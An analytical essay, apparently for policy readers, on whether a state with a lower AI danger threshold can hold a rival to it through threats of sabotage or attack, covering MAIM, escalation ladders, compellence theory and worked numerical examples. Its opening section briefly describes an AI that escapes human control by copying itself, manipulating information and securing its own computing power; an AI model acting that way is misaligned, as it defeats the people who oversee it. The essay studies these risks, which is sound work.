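# When rival states disagree about AI danger, does the more cautious one set the limit for both?

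## What an AI danger threshold is, and what it means for one to bind a rival

A state's AI danger threshold is the level of AI capability at which it would rather stop than go on, given its own estimate of the risk. When two states with different thresholds are building ever more capable AI, the one with the lower threshold is the cautious state and the other is the bolder state, regardless of which is ahead. If the bolder state's work reaches the cautious state's threshold, the cautious state can tolerate it, negotiate, or threaten to stop the bolder state's project. Strategists disagree about whether a threat would hold the bolder state to its rival's limit or persuade it to build faster.

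### Two dangers in a rival's project

A government watching a foreign AI project may fear two things. One is loss of control, when people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The other is decisive advantage, a lead in AI large enough for one state to dominate the others. Both fears centre on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks.

Loss of control would endanger every country, including the one that built the system. An AI that could copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power would have no particular tie to its country of origin. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) raises the possibility that sanctions and even military force would not work against it, because deterrence relies on an adversary that changes its behaviour to avoid punishment. The risk looks greatest during an intelligence recursion,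 in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement and each generation builds the next. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that if a state began one, even its allies would have good reason for grave concern.

Decisive advantage differs in that somebody gains from it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, define it as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. The leading state has little to fear from such an advantage, but its rivals may fear for their survival. Patell and Guest are not at all sure that AI could provide it, since the leading state would have to reduce the expected harm from a retaliatory attack to a level it could bear. They still worry about the perception, because a government that believed its existence was at stake might accept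 a risk of nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining such an advantage. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, distinguish decisive advantage from loss of control by who would end up in charge. A state with a decisive advantage could replace the present anarchy among states with a hierarchy under itself, whereas an AI that had escaped human control might take the top place.

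The two dangers also differ in how they affect the project's owner, who has a reason to halt if evidence shows that people may lose control of the system, but a reason to continue if it shows that the system will bring dominance. Evidence about loss of control could therefore, in principle, bring both states to the same limit.

### Danger threshold, action threshold and binding line

Suppose AI capability is measured on a scale from 0 to 100. A state's danger threshold is the level at which it would stop its own work, which is 50 for the cautious state and 80 for the bolder one. When the bolder state's project passes 50, the cautious state considers it too dangerous and could take preventive action. Preventive action is any step, from covert disruption to armed attack, that a state takes to stop a rival's AI project before it becomes dangerous. Because such action has serious drawbacks and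 may fail, the cautious state waits until the project reaches 60. This is its action threshold, the level of capability in a rival's project at which it would act to stop it.

Suppose the bolder state learns of this, believes it, and stops at 59 instead of going on to 80. The binding line is the level at which the bolder state actually stops or holds because of the other's threat, when it would otherwise have gone further. Here it is just under 60, which is higher than the 50 the cautious state wanted. If the cautious state's action threshold had been 90, the bolder state would have stopped at 80 anyway, and no line would have bound it.

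The gap between 50 and 60 exists because preventive action can fail and brings losses. Let H be the harm that the cautious state expects if the project continues, p the chance that preventive action succeeds, and C the loss the state expects from acting. Acting makes sense only when p × H is greater than C. If an attack has an even chance of working and would bring a loss equivalent to 10, H has to exceed 20 before the attack is worth making. Reliable sabotage that brought only small losses would narrow the gap, and the prospect of nuclear retaliation would widen it.

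The action threshold is usually higher than the danger threshold, but not always. A state that feared domination more than accident might be willing to build a system itself but refuse to let a rival have one. Its action threshold would then be lower than its danger threshold, and the rival would have some reason to ask which of the two fears motivated the threat.

### How two governments can look at the same system and disagree

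AI capability is harder to measure than a stock of planes or missiles, and Rendall and colleagues describe existing assessments of it as imprecise and often inaccurate. They expect different parties to reach different conclusions about how it affects the balance of power. Patell and Guest give the example of AlphaGo, the program with which Google DeepMind achieved superhuman play at Go. A private firm had built it to play a board game, yet Chinese military researchers connected the firm's abilities with the power of the American state.

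Forecasts also differ on how quickly an intelligence recursion would produce superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja report that most projections put it at months or years, which would leave rivals time to respond. David Abecassis, one of the critics they answer, argued that it could happen in days or weeks. A government would have to draw its line well before any recursion began if it believed Abecassis, but could wait and watch if it believed the longer estimates.

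Even two governments with identical forecasts might set different thresholds, because one will accept a chance of catastrophe that the other will not. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping talked about AI differently, but neither named a level of danger at which he would stop. Trump called superintelligence "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that when the two met that day, Xi wanted their countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control.

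### Threats to prevent and threats to stop

The standard vocabulary for threats between states comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966). Deterrence is a threat meant to keep an adversary from starting something. In the book's second chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling proposed the word "compellence" for a threat meant to make an adversary do something. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle 2020) makes clear that this includes stopping an action already begun. Schelling illustrates the difference with a blocked road. A driver who parks across the road deters others, because whoever comes along must decide whether to collide. Compelling the parked driver to move is harder, because the oncoming driver must go so fast that he can't stop in time and only the parked driver can prevent the crash.

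A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, while a compellent one needs a deadline that leaves the target enough time to comply. A compellent threat also has to specify how far the target must go back, whereas a deterrent threat only tells it to stop where it is. Complying with a compellent threat is more humiliating too, because everyone can see the state give way, whereas a state that is deterred can claim it never meant to act. Biddle cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who reviewed five empirical studies and concluded that compellence succeeds only about 35 percent of the time.

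A threat against an AI project already under way is closer to compellence than to deterrence. Schelling wrote that deterring the continuance of something an opponent is already doing "has some of the character of a compellent threat", since the opponent must change its behaviour and the threatening side may have to make the first move. The difficulty is smaller when the activity is distinct and well defined, like spy plane flights. Support for insurgents is complex and hard to observe, so even a demand to stop it altogether is ambiguous. AI development looks more like support for insurgents, because the same engineers and data centres can do both harmless and dangerous work.

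A cautious state can shift its threat back towards deterrence by forbidding a particular step that its rival has not yet taken, such as an intelligence recursion. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sets demanding conditions for this. The state must communicate its red lines clearly, be able to monitor whether they are crossed, and have both the means and the will to carry out its threat.

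The two sides may disagree about which of them is coercing the other. Hendrycks and Khoja report that Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, and his colleagues called threats to sabotage superintelligence projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and the threat is a form of self-defence. Which side seems coercive depends largely on whether one starts from a rival working peacefully in its laboratories or from a world in which nobody has superintelligence.

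Threats of either kind also contain an assurance, which is a promise that the threatening state will leave a compliant rival alone. Schelling observed that "One more step and I shoot" can deter only if the target believes it will be safe if it stops. Without that assurance the threat can backfire, because a state that expects an attack anyway has more reason to do the forbidden thing, and to do it quickly. Assurance is hardest to give when the target suspects containment, a policy of keeping a rival weaker or behind regardless of the risk from its technology.

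### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The most developed proposal for turning such threats into a stable arrangement is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published it in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They claim that no superpower will tolerate a rival's race for a monopoly of strategic power, because the rival's AI would threaten its survival whether or not the rival kept control of it. States will therefore act to disable threatening projects, and expecting this should deter everyone from trying. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked, but MAIM relies on disrupting projects in advance rather than on retaliation. *Against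 racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists the means as covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attack. Hendrycks and Khoja maintain that today's projects are exposed to all of these because data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have lax security, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. In their account, a project becomes a target when a rival perceives it as an imminent threat, so the two states need not agree on how dangerous it is.

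### What the bolder state can do

A bolder state that receives such a threat has six broad courses open to it, and it may combine them:

- stop the project, or the part of it that drew the threat;
- hold just below the line and keep working there;
- bargain, for instance by offering limits or inspections in return for something it wants;
- hide the work, so that the cautious state cannot tell when the project crosses the line;
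- harden the project, which means protecting or dispersing it so that outside action against it is less likely to work;
- speed up, in the hope of getting past the line before the cautious state can act.

The line binds the bolder state only if that state stops its project or holds it below the line. A bargain may also produce a limit, but the bolder state then accepts it partly for what it receives in return, and the agreed level may be far from the cautious state's action threshold. If the bolder state hides, hardens or speeds up its project, the project continues. Hardening might slow it, which Hendrycks and Khoja count in MAIM's favour, since money and effort spent on protection are not available for research. However, a slower project can still cross the line.

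An outsider may struggle to tell whether a line has bound anyone. Biddle notes that when a state refrains from something, nobody can know for certain that a threat was the reason. The bolder state that halts at 59 may have run short of chips, come to share its rival's view of the danger, or moved the work somewhere else.

Some people think the lower threshold sets the limit for both states, provided the cautious state can credibly threaten to act when that threshold is reached. They reason that the bolder state gains nothing from a project its rival will wreck before completion.

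Their opponents reply that the bolder state does not share the fear behind the threat and will see the threat as an excuse to hold it back. They expect that state to protect its project and race harder, so that both states reach dangerous levels of capability sooner than they would have without the threat.

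## The case that the lower threshold governs both states

The bolder state need not come round to its rival's view of AI for the lower threshold to limit it. It only has to recognise what the rival would do. The argument has four steps:

1. The cautious state comes to believe that the bolder state's project is too dangerous to tolerate.
2. This belief gives it sufficient reason to attack the project, whatever the bolder state thinks of the risk.
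3. The attack would probably wreck the project or delay it for a long time, and would bring the bolder state other losses too.
4. The bolder state foresees this and stops before its project reaches the level that would provoke an attack.

The argument starts from the claim in *Superintelligence Strategy* that projects can expect sabotage if any one rival considers their risk unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly write that projects can expect sabotage "whenever a rival perceives them as imminent threats". On this view, the cautious state does not have to prove it is right or wait to be harmed. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the prospect of sabotage can deter even if nobody could trace the saboteur.

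The bolder state's confidence does little to protect it. Its engineers may be sure that they can control the system, and they may be right, but the cautious state cannot easily check. Promises of peaceful use would not help much either. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that American promises about how a superintelligence would be used would reassure Russia. Proof that the Americans firmly controlled the system would calm Russian fears of a runaway AI, but might worsen fears of American domination.

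Political scientists have worked out the final step of the argument for military investments. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) modelled a state that can make an investment large enough to shift the balance of power quickly. If its adversaries can see perfectly whether it has invested, peace prevails. Monteiro explains in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* that the state does not invest because it expects that doing so would bring on a preventive war. This result no longer holds if the investment can stay hidden. The state may then hope to present its new strength as a fait accompli, and adversaries who suspect this may strike without conclusive evidence. If the same reasoning applies to AI, a cautious state might never need to attack its rival's laboratories if it could watch them. If it could not, it might attack a project that posed no threat. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*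 describes the favourable case, in which the threat of sabotage alone leads countries to police themselves.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the policy researcher Oscar Delaney puts rough odds on the argument, taking the United States as the leader in AI and China as the state that feels threatened. He gives about 70 percent to the claim that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives about 60 percent to China taking action that delays American development by at least six months. If China did that, he gives about 60 percent to the United States backing down rather than risking a world war. Together, these estimates give about a 25 percent chance that all three steps hold. He also notes that if the United States thought they were very likely to hold, its best strategy might be not to race, or at least "not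 to (visibly) race".

### The escalation ladder

A government that wanted to stop a foreign AI project would have many options short of bombing it. *Superintelligence Strategy* ranks the possible measures by severity on an escalation ladder. Espionage comes before the sabotage, cyberattacks and physical attacks that MAIM involves, and wider hostilities come after them. The paper presents the ladder as a description of how states are likely to behave, and its authors deny that they are advocating attacks on other countries' facilities.

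Delaney's escalation ladder starts with cyberattacks on training runs and data centres. It then moves up to unattributed sabotage, such as secretly hiring criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, then to assassinations of leading researchers and conventional missile strikes, and finally to nuclear weapons. He thinks China is much less likely to use the measures near the top than those near the bottom.

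The low rungs of the escalation ladder make it easier to believe that the cautious state would act. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals and prepare attacks on their technology, as Hendrycks and Khoja observe, and would readily do the same to an AI project. The bolder state would also learn from small attacks that its rival was becoming alarmed, and there would be time to negotiate before anyone fired a missile. If the bolder state instead hardened its project and refused to talk, Hendrycks and Khoja think that other states would have ample confirmation of its belligerent intentions and could justifiably consider going further.

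The cautious state could lose its options short of war, however. *Against racing to AGI* warns that better surveillance could make covert sabotage impossible, and that the leading projects could become highly resistant to cyberattack. Deterrence would then rest on ballistic missiles alone, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. The cautious state would have to either tolerate its rival's project or start a war, and the rival might reasonably guess that it would tolerate a great deal.

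### Why a vague line might still deter

The bolder state can stay below the more cautious state's threshold only if it has some idea where that threshold is. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that there is no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack. Delaney describes how a state could exploit this by "salami-slicing", adding computing power and enlarging its training runs a little at a time, so that no single step seems to justify a response.

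Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion would serve as a line, and that disruption would clearly be warranted if a rival began one on a huge scale. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that the United States would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its critical infrastructure with nuclear force. Nobody has specified how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the power grid. Delaney gives a similar example. Russia does not know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it would probably be more aggressive if it knew its incursions would go unpunished.

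Both examples concern events the victim would notice at once, such as a blackout or a jet in its airspace. A gradual increase in the share of research done by AI is harder to notice, so with a vague line, states would be uncertain about the facts as well as the limit. Hendrycks and Khoja also point to the law, where terms like "reasonable" constrain people without a precise definition. But courts settle disputes over what "reasonable" means, and there is no court to tell two governments whether an AI project has gone too far.

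Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line can be too vague. A threat to attack a rival that reached artificial general intelligence (AGI) would give the rival little idea of when to expect an attack, because people disagree so much about what the term covers. They want governments to start with an ambiguous line and clarify it through continuing talks about specific developments. If the talks failed, the bolder state would learn from the first small attacks that it had crossed the line.

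### An illustration in numbers

Several models of the AI race leave out threats of this kind. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that both countries have the same information and see the same benefits and risks. In their model, each country is more likely to speed up when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives the leading and lagging states separate risk thresholds, above which each would do best to pause even if the other raced on. If the risk lay between the two thresholds, one state would pause while the other continued.

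The following illustration, which uses imaginary figures, adds a threat to a disagreement like this. Let c be the capability of a state's most advanced AI system, on a scale from 0 to 100. The cautious state sees no risk of catastrophe up to 50, and above that it puts the chance at (c − 50)/100, so it thinks a system at 60 has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The bolder state sees no risk up to 80, and above that it puts the chance at (c − 80)/100. Each state would lose 1000 in a catastrophe, whichever of them had built the system, and a state gains 20 by going on with another round of development.

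Each state stops its own work when the expected loss from catastrophe equals the 20 it would gain. For the cautious state, this happens when 1000 × (c − 50)/100 = 20, which gives a danger threshold of 52. The same calculation for the bolder state gives 82. At its own threshold, each state believes the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent.

Suppose that attacking the bolder state's project would cause the cautious state a loss of 100 and has an even chance of working. Because the attack would work only half the time, it makes sense only if the expected loss from the project exceeds 200. The cautious state expects a loss of 200 when it puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent, which happens when c is 70. Its action threshold, and so the limit that could bind the bolder state, is therefore 70 rather than 52. As c rises from 52 to 70, the cautious state tolerates a risk that grows to ten times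 what it would accept from its own system.

A different cost would move the line. When the attack has an even chance of working, the action threshold is 50 plus a fifth of the cost:

| Cost of an attack to the cautious state | Cautious state's action threshold | Where the bolder state stops, if it believes the threat | Chance of catastrophe at that level, as the cautious state sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
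| 20 | 54 | Just under 54 | About 4% |
| 50 | 60 | Just under 60 | About 10% |
| 100 | 70 | Just under 70 | About 20% |
| 160 | 82 | 82, its own limit | 32% |
| 200 | 90 | 82, its own limit | 32% |

The cautious state is equally afraid in every row. But once an attack costs it 160 or more, its action threshold is at least 82, where the bolder state would stop anyway, so the bolder state's own limit governs. The threat of attack also has no effect on where the bolder state stops if an attack costs 100 but has less than about a 31 percent chance of working, because the action threshold then rises above 82.

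Real governments would weigh much more than an attack's cost and chance of success. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash develop a framework of variables that affect the risk of preventive war and apply it to AGI. Anything that made a government more reluctant to attack would raise its action threshold, even if its opinion of the danger stayed the same.

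### When the bolder state would comply

In the earlier case, the cautious state loses 100 from an attack and its action threshold is 70. The bolder state would like to continue to 82, which takes several rounds of development and, in this example, is worth 50 to it in total. It would lose 150 from any attack, and a successful one would also deprive it of the 50.

Let q be the bolder state's estimate of the chance that the cautious state will attack if the project passes 70. Since half of all attacks fail, the bolder state's expected gain from going on is 50 × (1 − q/2) − 150q, or 50 − 175q. This is negative when q is greater than 50/175, or about 29 percent. The bolder state therefore stops at 70 if q is higher than that, even though it still believes its project would be perfectly safe at 70.

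The bolder state can be deterred even if it thinks the chance of an attack is below 50 percent. Delaney's first two estimates together imply about a 42 percent chance that China would take action that caused a serious delay. The bolder state in the illustration would stop if it accepted that figure, although a government with more at stake would stop only if the chance were higher.

The argument depends heavily on how much the bolder state values passing 70. If passing 70 were worth 100 to it rather than 50, it would stop only if it put the chance of an attack above 50 percent. If passing 70 were worth more than 300, even a certain attack would not stop it, because half of all attacks fail and the potential gain would justify the risk. A government that expected a decisive advantage might well value passing 70 that highly. The argument is therefore strongest when the bolder state expects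 ordinary gains from AI, and weakest when it thinks it is close to dominating everyone else.

The damage an attack would do is just as important. Iskander Rehman and his colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that halting an AI project harms a state essentially as much as an attack would, since it loses the project either way. In the illustration, this would reduce the 150 to zero. The bolder state would then have nothing to lose by continuing, and would pass 70 however likely an attack was. The threat of attack can restrain it only if the attack would do damage beyond the loss of the forbidden work, for instance by destroying data centres that the state also uses for permitted work.

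Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats would be useful even against a state determined to continue. If other states reserved their severest threats for the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion, the determined state would have a reason to choose safer ones. Hardening its project against attack would also slow it down. These effects might delay a catastrophe or make it less likely, but that is a weaker claim than that the lower threshold governs both states.

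The calculation also assumes that the bolder state trusts the assurance that it will be safe if it stops at 70.

The same figures show how a vague line could deter. Suppose the bolder state is sure that its rival will attack somewhere between 60 and 80, but considers every level in that range equally likely. Each extra point of capability is worth about 4 to it, since the 12 points from 70 to 82 are worth 50. The first point above 60 brings a 5 percent chance of an attack that would set it back 150, an expected loss of 7.5. Further steps are riskier, because fewer levels remain at which the attack could come. The bolder state therefore does best to stop at 60, ten points below the real line. But vagueness helps the cautious state only if its rival's guesses are not too optimistic. If the bolder state had guessed that the line lay between 75 and 95, it would have gone past 70 and provoked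 an attack that neither side wanted.

### Why the lowest action threshold governs

The level of AI that a state fears limits other states only once that state is prepared to act. A government that expected catastrophe at 30 but could not reach its rival's data centres would not affect the rival's plans.

With more than two states, the one that sets the limit may not be the most cautious. Suppose a third state sees no risk below 60 and puts the chance of catastrophe at (c − 60)/100 above that. Its danger threshold is 62, so it is less worried than the cautious state, whose threshold is 52. But it has skilled hackers and little to fear from retaliation, so it would lose only 20 by attacking, and the attack would work 40 percent of the time. It would attack once it expected a loss of 50, which happens when c is 65. The bolder state would then have to stop at 65 rather than 70. Russia might be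 in roughly this position. Delaney thinks it may have more reason than China to attack American projects, because it cannot compete in AI by other means.

The threatened action also has to be severe enough to change the bolder state's mind. Suppose the cautious state could first try a covert operation that had a 10 percent chance of working, and would lose 10 by doing so. It would be willing to try this when c reached 60, well before it would consider an open attack. But if the bolder state would lose only 15 from the operation, it would carry on even if it were sure the operation was coming, because it could still expect to gain at least 50 × 0.9 − 15, or 30. Threats of milder action are therefore the most credible but the least likely to stop anyone by themselves. They influence the bolder state mainly by making it expect worse to follow. The binding limit is the lowest level at which some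 state would take action that hurt the bolder state more than continuing would help it.

### The unilateralist's curse

Without threats, the most willing state would decide for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied situations in which any member of a group can act in a way that affects everyone. In one example, any of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one concludes that it would do more good than harm and goes ahead, and the temperature falls for all of them.

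Everyone in their model wants the best for the group, but each member's estimate of the step's value contains a random error. If the step is harmful and each member has a chance p of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one of N members will take it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For a moderately harmful step, p is about 16 percent, so the chance that somebody in a group of four takes it is about half. The highest estimate in the group determines what happens, and it tends to be too high.

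Bostrom and colleagues show that the same problem arises in reverse when any member can block a step, as each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can, because the most pessimistic member then decides. A credible threat against AI projects would give the cautious state something like a veto, and so transfer the decision from the most optimistic government to one of the more fearful. But a Security Council veto requires only a vote, while stopping an AI project requires an attack that may fail, so a state's willingness to act matters as well as its pessimism. The members in the model disagree only about what would be best for everyone, whereas rival states also want different things.

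The comparison gives no reason to think the lower threshold is correct. When any member can block a project, the group tends to block too many good ones, because the most pessimistic estimate is usually below the true value. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that before blocking a project alone, a member should ask how valuable it is likely to be, given that everyone else thinks better of it. A cautious state that followed this advice would raise its threshold somewhat, and a bolder state that applied the same reasoning to its own optimism would lower its threshold. The cautious state could still reasonably prefer to block too much rather than too little, since a halted project can restart later and a catastrophe might be irreversible.

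## The case that threats look like containment and speed up the race

In the illustration above, the bolder state faces an attack at 70 over work it considers entirely safe, and it has to work out why its rival would threaten that. The rival may really be frightened, but a rival with no fear could make the same threat, because a state that halts its AI project ends up weaker than it would have been.

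Opponents of such threats expect the bolder state to suspect that the real aim is containment rather than safety. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers with no concrete evidence or experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. A government that took this view would struggle to believe that another government was ready to risk a war over it. Rendall and colleagues also suspect that some American groups, many in the technology industry, exaggerate China's part in an AI race for their own purposes. Officials in a bolder state could be just as suspicious of foreigners who warned them about catastrophe.

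### The security dilemma and the spiral model

The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained how states that want only to be safe can still become enemies. A security dilemma exists when the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. For example, a state that builds a navy to protect its shipping also gains the means to raid its neighbours' coasts and cut off their colonies. The neighbours then arm themselves, so the first state feels less safe and has a reason to build more ships. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* treats the dilemma as the rational foundation of what Jervis called the spiral model, in which states that seek only security drive each other into competition.

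A threat against an AI project can start a spiral of this kind. To make the threat believable, the cautious state prepares cyberweapons and missiles that could wreck its rival's data centres. The bolder state can't be sure that the cautious state would use them only against dangerous AI, especially if its own banks and factories depend on the same data centres. So it hides or disperses its work. The cautious state then sees less of the project, assumes the worst about the rest, and threatens to act sooner.

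The dilemma is worse when governments don't recognise it. Jervis points out that a government that knows its own intentions are peaceful may assume that others know this too, and take any objection as a sign of guilt. When the United States Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, Senator Tom Connally compared it to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation claiming the treaty was aimed at it should remember the biblical saying that the guilty flee when no one pursues them. A cautious state that believed it was protecting all of humanity could easily take its rival's protests as a sign of guilt too.

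Jervis doubted that coercion would work unless the coercing state could make a breakdown in relations the worst possible outcome for its rival. Otherwise the rival can refuse, and over time it is likely to conclude that the state making the threats is aggressive.

### Why each side gains by overstating its fear

Even a bolder state willing to listen would have reason to discount its rival's warnings, because if the most fearful state sets the limit, any state can lower it by appearing more fearful than it is. If the cautious state in the illustration could persuade its rival that it saw risk from 30 upwards rather than from 50, the rival would expect an attack at 50 rather than 70 and stop there. The cautious state would give up nothing by making this claim. The bolder state could do the same by claiming to be alarmed about the cautious state's project.

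James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), showed why such claims carry so little information. He asked why two states that would both lose from a war don't tell each other what they would fight over. In his model, one state decides how much to take from another, which then either accepts the loss or fights. The second state can announce beforehand what it considers worth fighting for. If an announcement could persuade the first state to take less, the second state would make it whether or not it was willing to fight. The first state knows this, so it ignores the announcement, and the risk of war is the same as if nobody had spoken.

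Fearon's main example is the crisis of July 1914. On 18 July the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" over Austria's plans to crush Serbia. Three days later the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect because German leaders knew Russia had a reason to exaggerate, but Russia did go on to fight.

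Fearon argues that a state can make its warnings informative by making a sacrifice that a less determined state would avoid. It might mobilise troops, build weapons, sign an alliance or make a public promise that would embarrass its leaders if they broke it. In a dispute over AI, these signals can convince the bolder state that its rival would attack, but they don't show why. A government that wanted to hold its rival down permanently might mobilise as readily as one terrified of runaway AI.

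Secrecy in AI development makes the motive even harder to check. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, notes that satellites can show a data centre's size but not which algorithms it runs. If a cautious state truthfully reported that its unreleased systems had behaved alarmingly, its rival could not easily confirm it.

### What the bolder state learns from a one-sided demand

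The form of the demand also affects what the bolder state believes. Suppose it first thinks there is a 40 percent chance that its rival's fear is real and a 60 percent chance that the rival is pursuing containment. The rival then demands that the bolder state halt its work, without offering to do the same. The bolder state thinks a frightened rival would make this demand half the time, since it might instead have proposed a limit for both, and a rival pursuing containment would make it 90 percent of the time.

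In 100 such cases, 40 rivals would be frightened, and 20 of them would make the demand. The other 60 would be pursuing containment, and 54 of them would make it. Only 20 of the 74 demands would come from frightened rivals, so the bolder state should put the chance that the fear is real at 27 percent. If its rival later made another one-sided demand, and the same odds applied, the figure would fall to 17 percent. The bolder state would be reasoning correctly both times, even if its rival really was frightened.

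The result depends on how much more often a rival seeking containment would make the demand than a frightened one would. If a frightened rival would also make it 90 percent of the time, the bolder state would learn nothing from the demand, and its belief would stay at 40 percent. That is quite possible, because a government that feared losing control of AI might trust its own engineers, distrust foreign ones, and so sincerely demand a one-sided halt. The bolder state would see this only if it imagined how its own laboratories looked from abroad.

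Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, argued that decision-makers tend to fit new information into the picture they already have, especially when the information is ambiguous and they are confident of the picture. He cited an experiment in which people took longer to recognise playing cards with the suits and colours reversed than normal cards, and at first sometimes mistook them for normal ones. A government might find it equally hard to recognise a sincere warning from a supposed enemy. But Jervis wrote that if a government has good grounds for thinking another state aggressive, it is logical to be suspicious of that state's moves.

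How the bolder state interprets a demand therefore depends heavily on its relationship with its rival. If it had started out 80 percent confident that the rival was sincere, the same demand would have left it 69 percent confident. If it had started at 10 percent, it would have ended at about 6 percent. The containment argument is strongest for established rivals, whose threats also matter most.

### A cautious leader

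When the cautious state is ahead in AI, its demand that the rival stop can look like an attempt to keep its lead. A leader that stops at its own danger threshold will eventually be overtaken by a bolder rival that continues, so it has a selfish reason to want the rival stopped even if it does not fear an accident. The bolder state will be particularly suspicious if the leader forbids it to reach a level the leader has already passed.

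A government that leads in AI may sincerely but wrongly think that its lead threatens nobody, as Britain did about its navy before the First World War. Britain had the strongest navy in Europe and objected that Germany's new fleet could only be an offensive weapon. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct. Germany did intend its fleet for use against Britain, but Britain could seize German colonies and trade in any quarrel.

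Some plans for AI would make this suspicion very reasonable. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed that the United States compete fiercely for superintelligence, spend part of its lead on safety work, and then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that he seemed to assume the United States could intimidate China into accepting the regime, or disarm and overthrow its government with acceptable losses. From China's point of view, the regime would come from a country that had just beaten it and wanted to make its victory permanent.

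A leader's promises would not solve the problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* explains that a country with a decisive advantage could break any earlier agreement, because by definition nobody could meaningfully constrain it, so a follower that halted would be relying on the leader's goodwill.

### A cautious laggard

When the cautious state is behind, its rival may suspect instead that it wants time to catch up. Its demand can look one-sided even if it applies to everyone. Suppose the bolder state has reached 68 and the cautious state 45. A rule that nobody may pass 70 would stop the bolder state almost at once but leave the cautious state 25 points of room to catch up. The cautious state might insist that it would stop at its own danger threshold of 52, but the bolder state would have to take its word for it.

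A state that is behind in AI can also sincerely fear domination by a rival rather than loss of control over AI. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' work or stealing the rivals' best models. A government that hoped to steal the models it wanted to stop would be worried mainly about domination. The bolder state could accept that this fear was real and still see no reason to think its own project unsafe.

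A halt should be easier to reverse when the threat comes from a laggard than when it comes from a leader. A bolder leader that halts can watch for signs that its rival is using the time to catch up, and resume work if it is, whereas a bolder laggard may never get another chance to catch up if it halts while the leader continues. Mistrust therefore seems likely to weaken a leader's threats more than a laggard's. But a bolder state that is already ahead may expect to gain so much by continuing that it ignores a laggard's threat even when it trusts the laggard completely.

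### Why mistrust matters if the threat is real

A threat can work even if the state making it lies about its motive. The calculation in the previous section used only the chance of an attack and the damage it would do, so the bolder state could think its rival was lying and still stop at 70. A rival bent on containment might even be more willing to attack than one that fears AI.

Mistrust makes the bolder state harder to deter, because it no longer expects halting to keep it safe. The earlier calculation assumed that a bolder state that stopped at 70 would give up the 50 it hoped to gain but lose nothing else. A bolder state that suspects containment expects its rival to keep building, or to make further demands once the first has succeeded. Suppose it expects to lose 50 in position as a result. Continuing is still worth 50 − 175q, where q is the chance of an attack, but halting is now worth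 −50. The bolder state stops only if 50 − 175q is less than −50, which requires q to be greater than 100/175, or about 57 percent, compared with 29 percent when it trusted its rival.

| What the bolder state expects to lose by halting | Chance of attack needed to make it stop |
|---|---|
| 0 | More than 29% |
| 50 | More than 57% |
| 100 | More than 86% |
| 125 or more | No chance is high enough |

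If the bolder state would lose 125 by halting, it does no worse by continuing, even when an attack is certain. These figures assume that a state that fights on keeps its position even if the attack succeeds. If it would instead lose as much position from a successful attack as from halting, the chance of attack needed to deter a state that would lose 50 by halting would be 50 percent rather than 57 percent. Threats would then fail completely only when the loss from halting reached 250.

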